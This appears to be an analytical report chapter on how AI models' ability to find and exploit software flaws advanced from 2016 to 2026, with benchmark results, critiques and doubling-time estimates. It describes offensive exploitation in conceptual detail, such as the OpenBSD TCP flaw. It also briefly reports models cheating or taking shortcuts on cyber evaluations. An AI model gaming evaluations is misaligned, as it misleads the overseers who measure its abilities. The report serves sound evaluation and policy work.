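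DARPA had made the contest much easier than working on real software. The organisers wrote programs with deliberate flaws for it, and ran them on a stripped-down operating system with only seven basic operations, where Linux has hundreds. Mayhem then competed against the best human teams in the DEF CON conference's hacking contest, on the same simplified system, and came last. So in 2016 a machine could find, exploit and repair flaws on its own, but only in this simplified setting and less well than skilled people.

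DARPA tried again with language models in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. This time the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software. The teams' systems had to find the flaws, supply an input that triggered each one, and write a repair that left the software working. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

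The 2025 systems found 18 real flaws by accident in software that people use, which no system in the 2016 final could have done. But the 2025 contest rewarded repairs and did not require an exploit that takes control of a machine, so we can't tell from it whether the systems could have written one. The contestants also knew that there was something to find, as in a capture-the-flag exercise.

### GPT-4 and the 87 percent

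The first language-model result to attract wide attention came in April 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Richard Fang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 15 N-days, mostly in websites and open-source packages, and gave a simple GPT-4 agent the public description of each. The agent exploited 13 (87%). GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two widely used scanning tools exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited one (7%).

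The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that the agent may have done little more than look up exploits, since it could search the web and working exploits for many of the flaws were already public. Fang and his colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that GPT-4 still exploited 9 of those 11. That rules out memorized exploits for those 9 flaws, but the agent could still have found exploits online. Outsiders could not check whether it had, because the team did not release its prompts or its agent.

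Another limit is that many of the 15 flaws were mistakes in web applications, where an attack can be as simple as typing something unexpected into a form. BUSBY's developers worked mostly on memory corruption and similar flaws in operating systems and other widely used software. The paper's most informative result is the drop from 87% to 7%, which suggests that in early 2024 the best model could often use a description to find a known flaw but could almost never find the flaw without one.

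Most models were a long way behind the best. In early 2025 the security company Forescout tested 50 of them, including open-weight and underground ones, on a few discovery and exploitation tasks. About half failed each of the discovery tasks, and 93% failed the harder of the two exploit-writing tasks. The results are a good guide to what an ordinary criminal could get that spring, but they are of little use for judging what a well-funded lab could do, because one very good model barely changes an average over 50.

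### New flaws in real software

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, the successor to Project Zero's Naptime scaffold, had found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. The team had given the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related mistakes that remained. SQLite's developers repaired the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. The Google team then tried to find the flaw again by fuzzing, but 150 hours of processor time did not turn it up.

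Google called it the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. But the team wrote that, for now, a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective.

In May 2025, Sean Heelan, an independent researcher who has worked on automatic exploit generation for years, ran a test that was more revealing because he counted the failures. He had found a flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of the relevant code, with no tools, and asked it 100 times to look for problems of that type. It found his flaw in 8 runs and reported something false in 28. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. When Heelan raised the amount of code to about 12,000 lines, o3 found the flaw only once in 100 runs, but in its other answers he noticed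 a similar zero-day flaw that he hadn't known about.

An 8% success rate is enough for a search that can run 100 times for around $100. The hard part was sorting the results, because o3 produced more than three false reports for every true one. Heelan had to pick out the true ones himself, which he could do because he already knew the code very well. The model saved an expert some time but would not have been much use to a beginner.

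In August 2025, Google's Heather Adkins announced that Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in open-source software. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 validated flaws. The rise from one to 20 to more than 500 in 15 months is an unreliable measure of progress, because the two companies searched different software, spent different (and mostly unpublished) amounts, and used their own rules for what to count. A larger budget alone would have raised the total. It is safer to rely on changes in what the models could do without help. Big Sleep started from a recent code change that pointed it roughly in the right direction, whereas Opus 4.6 found its own starting point in GhostScript's old security fixes.

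### Exploits by January 2026

The ability to find flaws improved before the ability to exploit them, and Heelan again has some of the best evidence on when exploitation caught up. In January 2026 he gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked for working exploits. The six scenarios had different goals and combinations of modern protections. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 a little over three hours and cost about $50.

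Three hours is much less than the 22 days a BUSBY developer took at the median, but QuickJS is far smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome or Firefox, and nobody would pay millions for an exploit of it. A skilled person might also have needed much less than 22 days for this target. Heelan noted that the agents defeated the protections using gaps that human exploit writers also use, rather than inventing new methods. The way they combined the gaps for this flaw was new.

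Opus 4.5 could write exploits in January, but its successor, Opus 4.6, had a near-zero success rate in Anthropic's internal tests. The difference in targets probably explains most of this gap, since an exploit for a small program takes fewer consecutive steps than one for a browser. Heelan also allowed his agents tens of millions of tokens for each attempt.

Heelan concluded that people should start planning for a world in which the number of exploits a group can produce depends on its token budget and no longer on how many hackers it employs. He said his experiment did not cover operations inside a network, where a mistake can alert the defender and end the attempt. The change in exploit development, at least, was well under way before Mythos. The Cyber Grand Challenge was almost ten years old by then, but most of the progress on real software had come in the 15 months after Big Sleep's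 first find.

### What Britain's cyber agency expected

Forecasters in 2025 had much of this evidence. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 7 May 2025, drew on classified intelligence as well as public sources. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so it is closer than most forecasters to people who do this work for a state. In January 2024 it had made a fairly general forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years.

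The 2025 forecast was more specific, and its most important prediction was right. It said the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It expected skilled groups to use AI to find and exploit more zero-days by 2027, and warned that "technical surprise is likely". It also gave only a remote chance that everybody would have access to AI for defence by 2027. That looks right so far, since Anthropic first shared Mythos with about fifty companies.

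The forecast is best known for a more reassuring judgement, that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, which some readers may have mistaken for a "no". The judgement held up to February 2026. Even in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, where Claude did most of the work, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. But February 2026 was only nine months into the forecast, and the models of that spring were much stronger than any the agency could have tested.

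The agency's forecast was less accurate about who would have the ability. It wrote that in the near term only highly capable states, with the necessary money, training data and expertise, could use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. It expected others to adapt commercial and open-source models to improve what they could already do. Its discussion of zero-days was about skilled groups that could adjust models for the purpose or build "sovereign AI systems dedicated to vulnerability exploitation".

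NCSC may still be right about operations, for the reasons Smeets gives. But eight months after the forecast, Heelan had produced dozens of exploits using two publicly available commercial models. Three months later, the strongest known system for producing exploits belonged to a company that had not set out to build one.

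## The jump of April 2026: what Claude Mythos Preview could do and how it was tested

In the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had a small team use it to search open-source software for unknown flaws and write exploits for any it found. They also tried it on closed-source browsers and operating systems, after it reconstructed approximate source code from the compiled programs.

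Anthropic used the same simple scaffold as with earlier models, so better tools can't explain why this search went better. The copies of the model worked without an internet connection, and each searched a different file, which kept them from all finding the same flaw. A final copy checked the reports and rejected even correct ones if they concerned problems hardly any user would meet.

### A mistake that looked harmless

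The most serious flaw the team found in OpenBSD had been in its code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, for 27 years. When pieces of a transmission go missing, the receiving computer can report which pieces arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps so it can resend what is missing. The code that updates this list contains two mistakes. It checks that the end of a reported range makes sense but does not check the start. And if one report both closes the only gap and opens a new one, the program tries to attach the new gap to a list entry it has just deleted, and the machine crashes.

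Neither mistake does any damage alone. A wrong start usually changes nothing, and no report should be able to close the only gap and open a new one, because its starting number would have to be both lower than one value and higher than another. But TCP's numbers wrap round to zero after about 4.3 billion, so two numbers half the count apart have no clear order, just as 7 on a clock face is as far ahead of 1 as it is behind it. If a report gives a false starting number about halfway round the count, OpenBSD's comparison finds it both lower than the first value and higher than the second.

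This probably explains why people and fuzzers missed it. A reviewer who noticed only one of the mistakes could dismiss it by showing that the missing check was harmless or that the program would never reach the deleted entry. A fuzzer would have to send a suitable number while the list held exactly one gap, and ordinary traffic never contains such a number. To find the flaw, someone has to suspect both mistakes and work out how the arithmetic connects them. Mythos did this with no human help after the initial instruction.

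### From crashes to takeovers

Anthropic's best-known comparison of Mythos with Opus 4.6 uses flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29 attempts.

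The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, many of which may exploit the same few flaws. The test also imitated only the Firefox process that runs a web page's code, without the sandbox that a real attacker would have to escape. The comparison between the two models is still fair because both faced the same simplified target.

Anthropic also regularly tests its models on much more software, about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. The models get one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data gets into a program. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each attempt, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and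 4, and ten at tier 5, each in a different, fully patched program.

Mythos caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but it achieved ten takeovers while Opus 4.6 achieved none. We would expect this pattern if Mythos had become more reliable at each step. Ten takeovers in 7,000 attempts is only one per 700, but the low rate matters little when a machine can make all 7,000 attempts.

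The clearest public example of a complete attack is on FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos searched hundreds of files over several hours and found a 17-year-old flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a machine running a common file-sharing service. It then wrote the exploit, even though the attack code it needed was about five times too big for the space available. An outside company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it, so Mythos's advance was doing it alone. The flaw was also easier to exploit than it sounds because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, the usual protections happened not to cover that code.

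Mythos failed on some better-defended targets. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker could trigger some of these over a network, but after several thousand scans Mythos had not turned any of those into a working remote attack. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it, each by chaining two to four flaws. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not exploit it.

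Anthropic's most alarming result is a web page that lets an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. Mythos found the browser flaws and built the first part of the attack by itself, but the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more severe. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos took hours to write exploits that professional testers estimated would have taken them weeks. The testers' estimate roughly matches the median of 22 days that BUSBY's developers took, though the testers never did the work.

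### What outsiders could check in April

When Anthropic published these results, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so outsiders could examine only a few cases, such as the flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and FFmpeg, and had to rely on Anthropic's account of the rest.

Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched Mythos's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, if the other reports are as good, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

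But Anthropic sent the most severe reports to the contractors first, so the 198 were not a random sample. Anthropic also paid the contractors, and it does not say whether they saw the model's rating before giving their own. The agreement is good evidence that Mythos can tell serious flaws from trivial ones, which matters a lot to anyone who has to read the reports. It is much weaker evidence for the total, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws Mythos could exploit.

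For some of the secret flaws and exploits, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had it in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Carlini and colleagues admit that nobody can tell from a fingerprint what the document contains, and that it could even be empty.

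The British government's AI Security Institute did get to test the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute calls it "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

### Harder tests in May

Mythos had nearly reached the maximum score on the existing tests, and in May 2026 two academic groups published harder ones. Both new tests start from flaws that are already public, so they measure only exploitation.

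In ExploitBench, Mythos used 18 of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to run its own code, while publicly available models did so with one at most. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per flaw, each with up to 300 rounds of thinking and acting, and counted the best result. The better public models mostly got stuck inside V8's sandbox. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control over memory inside the sandbox on 16 flaws and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 12, but neither escaped it. GPT-5.5 escaped on two flaws and Mythos on 21. On the flaws where Mythos ran its own code, it typically succeeded in two of its three attempts.

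Lee and Brumley don't think higher spending explains Mythos's better results, although an attempt with it cost $204 on average, against $51 with GPT-5.5. Many of the weaker models' attempts stalled with plenty of their 300 rounds left. If those models had only lacked time, most of their failures would have come at the 300-round limit.

A stronger objection is that the models may be reproducing exploits from their training data, since the flaws are public and people have written about how to exploit some of them. The grading program blocks the crudest copying by changing the memory layout between rounds, and it rejected 429 submissions that relied on fixed addresses. The models could still reuse general techniques from their training, as human experts reuse what they have learned. In at least one case, Mythos seems to have done more than that. Its exploit followed a plan that Lee had discussed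 privately with another exploit writer, which both had dismissed as too complicated. Lee knew of no public information about the technique.

These scores don't measure how often such exploits would work in real attacks. Lee and Brumley gave the models the exact version of V8 as well as the fix. They did not test whether an exploit could get past security software, keep control of a machine afterwards, or work when the attacker isn't sure which version the target runs.

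The other test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), covers many more flaws, with 898 from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The researchers gave each model a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix, and allowed one two-hour attempt. To succeed, a model had to run code that should have been off limits and use it to fetch a secret. For the main test, the researchers switched off standard defences such as the random placement of programs in memory. They then repeated the successful cases with the defences on.

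| Model | Exploited the given flaw, defences off | Still succeeded with defences on | Fetched the secret through any flaw, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |

Mythos's 157 successes are 17% of the total, but some of the 898 flaws are impossible to exploit in this way. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the benchmark's creators privately estimated that 60 to 70% can be exploited with defences off. On that estimate, Mythos succeeded on about a quarter of the exploitable flaws. When Anthropic allowed six hours per flaw, Mythos was still adding successes well after two hours, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

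Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 is very large on both tests, but its lead over GPT-5.5 depends on the defences. With V8's defences on, Mythos kept 17 of its V8 successes on ExploitGym and GPT-5.5 kept three, which fits the wide gap on ExploitBench. With those defences off, the two models were much closer. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 was ahead by 22 successes to 12 with defences off and by eight to three with them on.

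Anthropic was closely involved in both tests. It ran the Mythos attempts itself, and two of its researchers co-wrote the ExploitGym paper with people from OpenAI and Google. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the results, states that every model in ExploitGym had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos got an extra file of instructions. Those instructions may have helped a little, but they are very unlikely to explain a rise from 15 successes to 157. Anthropic's account also puts Mythos's ExploitBench score at 21 of 41, because it adds successes from a variant in which the testing software urged models to continue or to wrap up.

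Cheng and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts (blockchain programs that hold money) that thieves had robbed in 2026. The thefts came to light after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Mythos was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts in simulation. It took a total of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model, but its success on every contract is the more useful result because a total over 12 cases can depend heavily on one or two large ones.

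### One flaw in curl

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, Daniel Stenberg's data-transfer tool. Anthropic offered him access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, but he never received it. So someone who already had the model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him and sent a report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a collection of his blog posts, that his team spent hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and saw no sign that it found flaws better than earlier tools. He added that curl was only one project and that Mythos might do much better on others.

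One reply is that curl had few flaws left to find. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more security flaws. Epoch AI infers that these tools had already found whatever Mythos could have found there.

By late May, however, Stenberg's team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for curl's next release, a record for the project, and outside researchers using AI were sending in more than one report a day. Some of the twelve may have been reported before the scan or involve code that changed after it. Still, Mythos probably read the code containing several of these flaws and missed them. That supports Stenberg's view, at least for a first scan by someone outside the project. Carlini and colleagues had needed about a thousand runs to get their results on OpenBSD.

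The curl scan also only looked for flaws. Stenberg was right that Mythos was not much better than other tools at that task, but Anthropic was mainly worried about exploitation, which he did not test.

### Small models and isolated code

Many of the sceptics cited a broader argument from the security company Aisle, whose system had found over 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities since it began running in mid-2025. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws from Anthropic's announcement and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model identified the whole chain of mistakes and another identified part of it, while a third labelled the code safe.

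Fort concludes that a company's advantage comes from the system around the model and the security expertise built into that system. The Decoder drew a similar conclusion from Fort's study and one other in its news report *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

However, Aisle's models did not have to search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they had very detailed help, including being told which code to look at.

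A bigger problem emerged soon after publication, when a reader showed one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only one correctly cleared the repaired code in all three runs, and three got it wrong every time.

This makes the eight-out-of-eight result almost meaningless on its own, because a program that always answered "vulnerable" would get the same score. In a made-up example, a project has 10,000 functions, and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags half of the safe functions produces about 5,000 false alarms. If it flags only 1% of the safe functions, it produces about 100. Most of the value of a better model could easily come from this reduction in false alarms.

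Fort accepts that false alarms are a problem and says the surrounding system has to catch them. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he complains that critics confuse his "toy experiments" with Aisle's full system, which he says matches and sometimes surpasses Mythos at finding zero-days. Aisle's record shows that a good team could find serious flaws in hardened software without Mythos. But Fort has a commercial reason to stress the system over the model, and his argument is mostly about discovery. He did not test whether the small models could complete an exploit, and he grants that Mythos really stands out in the most inventive step of the FreeBSD attack.

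### More flaws or more searching

Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect greater spending on searches as well as a much better model. Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to search with, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them.

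Reports from companies with early access are also inconclusive. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but its claim also covered OpenAI's models. XBOW, another security company, compared six frontier models on its own test of attacks on websites. Epoch AI used those scores in its analysis but could not confirm how XBOW had produced them, so they deserve little weight.

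Somebody would have to run an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from spending. Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points comes closest, because each model got one attempt at each, although Mythos may have used more computing per attempt. Most of the crashes at tiers 1 and 2 show only that a model found a bug, and Mythos did a little over twice as well as Opus 4.6 at those tiers. ExploitGym offers another hint, because models sometimes fetched the secret through a flaw they had found themselves or remembered, instead of the one they had been given. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times and Mythos 69 times. Mythos was therefore probably better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws, but these results show little sign of the huge lead it had in exploiting them.

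Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion in June 2026. It judged Mythos a large advance in exploit development, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws for a fixed budget. It thinks the gains in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. This is partly because a model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real.

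Epoch AI also explains why some early comparisons showed no difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Some used an older internal version of Mythos, which was about level with GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

### Trained skill or by-product

Premise 2, that hacking expertise comes with general progress in code and reasoning, depends heavily on Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos for these skills. That statement does not rule out training that taught them indirectly. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos to exploit some known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Anthropic may also have trained it on programming tasks that are close to security work, such as finding memory errors or fixing old security bugs. A company could give a model thousands of such tasks and still truthfully say that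 it never explicitly trained the model to write exploits. Premise 2 would then hold for labs that train on similar tasks, but not necessarily for every lab that builds a good programming model.

The test scores fit the by-product explanation but don't prove it. OpenAI's models improved at about the same time, from 54 successes on ExploitGym for GPT-5.4 to 120 for GPT-5.5, as one would expect if the skill comes with general progress. However, the scores would look the same if both companies had quietly trained their models to exploit flaws. Opus 4.7 fits the by-product explanation less well, because it is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved only seven ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited, so its low score may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill.

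Scores from later models will be harder to interpret. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench for training as well as testing, and they withhold none of its 41 flaws. Since May 2026, any lab has been able to train a model on its automatically graded browser exploitation tasks. Mythos predates the benchmark and can't have trained on it, although most of the flaws were public before April.

Only Anthropic has the evidence that could settle the question for Mythos. An auditor with access to the list of training tasks could count how many involved security. Anthropic could also train a smaller model without those tasks and see whether it still learned to write exploits.

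## How the rate of progress is measured

A percentage score is a poor measure of progress over several years. A test that every model fails in 2024 can be too easy by 2026, and nobody can say what score on a harder test would match 60% on the old one. For software work, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a unit that stays the same from test to test. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in that human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a horizon of one hour at 50% succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model itself takes.

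The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small Australian group called Lyptus Research have applied this method to hacking. Both report a doubling time, which is how long it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. These figures are the main evidence for premise 3, that improvement arrives in steps of months.

### From timed experts to a trend line

Researchers first determine how long each task in a set takes a person, by timing security experts or asking experts to estimate. AISI uses its "narrow cyber suite", in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained target. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

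The researchers then run each model on every task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so they fit a falling curve to the results. A common form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls.

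Setting p to 0.8 in the same curve gives the 80% horizon, t = h × 0.25^(1/k). If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Two studies that use different success rates can therefore publish very different horizons for the same model and both be right.

Finally, the researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon is H₀ today and the doubling time is D, the horizon after time T is

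H = H₀ × 2^(T/D)

and the time needed to reach a horizon H is D × log₂(H/H₀). A doubling time of eight months means growth of 2.8 times a year, and one of four months means growth of eight times a year.

If researchers overestimate how long tasks take people by the same factor for every task, all the horizons are too long but the doubling time stays the same. If they overestimate long tasks more than short ones, progress looks faster than it is. For example, if they are right about ten-minute tasks but record a ten-hour task as twenty hours, a rise in the horizon from ten minutes to ten hours counts as 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, and a true doubling time of 5.5 months comes out as 4.7 months.

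### Eight months, then less than five

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, repeated AISI's November estimate that the time horizon of models on cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. The best models' time horizon at a 50% success rate had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI described eight months as an upper bound, so it already thought progress might be faster.

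AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. By then, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Progress probably did get faster after 2024, but a good part of the fall from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February may come from changes in method. The earlier chart goes back to early 2023, while the later estimate starts in late 2024, with the appearance of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The human times also changed, because the chart in the *Trends Report* used only experts' estimates, while AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks by May.

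The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks over the same period, although both figures are based on many of the same models.

### Six long tasks

A horizon estimate is limited by the longest tasks in the test. AISI's suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI has few human timings for these six. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, which keeps models from different years comparable but makes all of them look weaker than they are.

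Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. This is called saturation, and it undermines the calculation because the fit can't show where success drops without tasks that the model fails. If a model solves every task up to 12 hours long, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours.

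Repeated attempts on the same six tasks provide little evidence about the tasks AISI didn't include. A model able to solve 80% of all tasks of this length would have about a 26% chance of being able to solve six chosen at random (0.8⁶), and a model able to solve only 61% would have about a 5% chance. Mythos's perfect result is therefore good evidence that it could do most such tasks, but it doesn't establish a time horizon.

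Some successes may also come from cheating or shortcuts. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer through a shortcut, as GPT-4 Turbo did on some of Glazunov and Brand's puzzles, and the evaluators don't notice, they will overestimate its horizon.

### Lyptus and its ten professionals

The other series began as a side project by Peters (2025). *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* used five existing tests with tasks that take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. Peters found that the horizon doubled about every five months, and that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert six minutes. AISI's figure for the same time and success rate was over an hour, at least ten times as long.

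Peters (2025) called his study, *Extending cyber task horizons*, a rough research note. In it he says that he gave each model only one attempt per task, relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times, and took all his data on longer tasks from capture-the-flag competitions. In the comments on a copy posted to LessWrong, he agreed that the human times in Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles, were not very comparable with other timings. He had used them as the main reference point for his other estimates, and thought this might explain much of why his horizons were so far below METR's for software.

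Peters and Jack Payne then repeated the work properly. The new study was the first publication of Lyptus, a not-for-profit that Peters describes in a grant update to *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study had 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of an AI newsletter, the tasks came from seven tests, including two that use known vulnerabilities in real software.

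Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The first figure can be checked with the formula above. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 30 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of 3.2 hours. That is a 384-fold increase in about seven years, or 8.6 doublings of 9.8 months each. Changing the starting year changed the result by about four months, even though the tasks and experts stayed the same, which is another reason not to infer too much from AISI's revision.

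Lyptus's doubling time since 2024 is close to AISI's 4.7 months, even though the two groups used different success rates and different sets of tasks. Either figure is therefore unlikely to come from an oddity in one test. But both groups used METR's method, tested many of the same models, and relied a good deal on puzzle-like tasks. If such tasks are unusually easy for AI, both results would be wrong in the same way.

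### The effect of a larger budget

Lyptus gave its models two million tokens per task. When it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The fivefold increase in tokens therefore added 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's own rate.

Extra budget used to matter less. In March 2026 AISI, working with the security company Irregular, wrote that many earlier models soon stopped making progress, however long they ran, because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures. This began to change with the November 2025 models.

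AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, explains why a fixed token budget distorts horizons in particular. For 78 of its cyber tasks, AISI compared the human time with the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed. The tokens rose roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twenty times longer needed about 8 to 20 times as many. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are the ones that determine a long horizon. AISI adds that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. These round numbers rise faster than its exponent allows, so they are only a very rough guide.

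AISI estimated the best models' time horizon at 80% success to be roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million.

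The fourteen-hour horizon is longer than the longest task AISI had in May, so it depends on extending the curve past the tested tasks. The two-hour horizon looks low, given that GPT-5.5 had solved five of the six longest tasks within the same budget. The July estimates used a penalised fit, which keeps a horizon from growing towards infinity when a model almost never fails, and this probably explains part of the difference. Models also fail some tasks that people finish quickly, which lowers the curve.

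| Estimate | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | five years to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months at most | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
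| Lyptus, 2026 | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4 times |
| AISI, July 2026, 2.5 million tokens | past year | 80% | 67 to 91 days | 16 to 44 times |
| AISI, July 2026, 50 million tokens | past year | 80% | 40 to 50 days | 160 to 560 times |

If the trend in the last row continued, the horizon would grow from 14 hours to more than a year of full-time work by mid-2027. A handful of models released within one year is far too little evidence for that forecast, but it is better evidence that the older doubling times were too long for anyone willing to pay for long runs. As of late November 2026, AISI's posts included no newer estimate.

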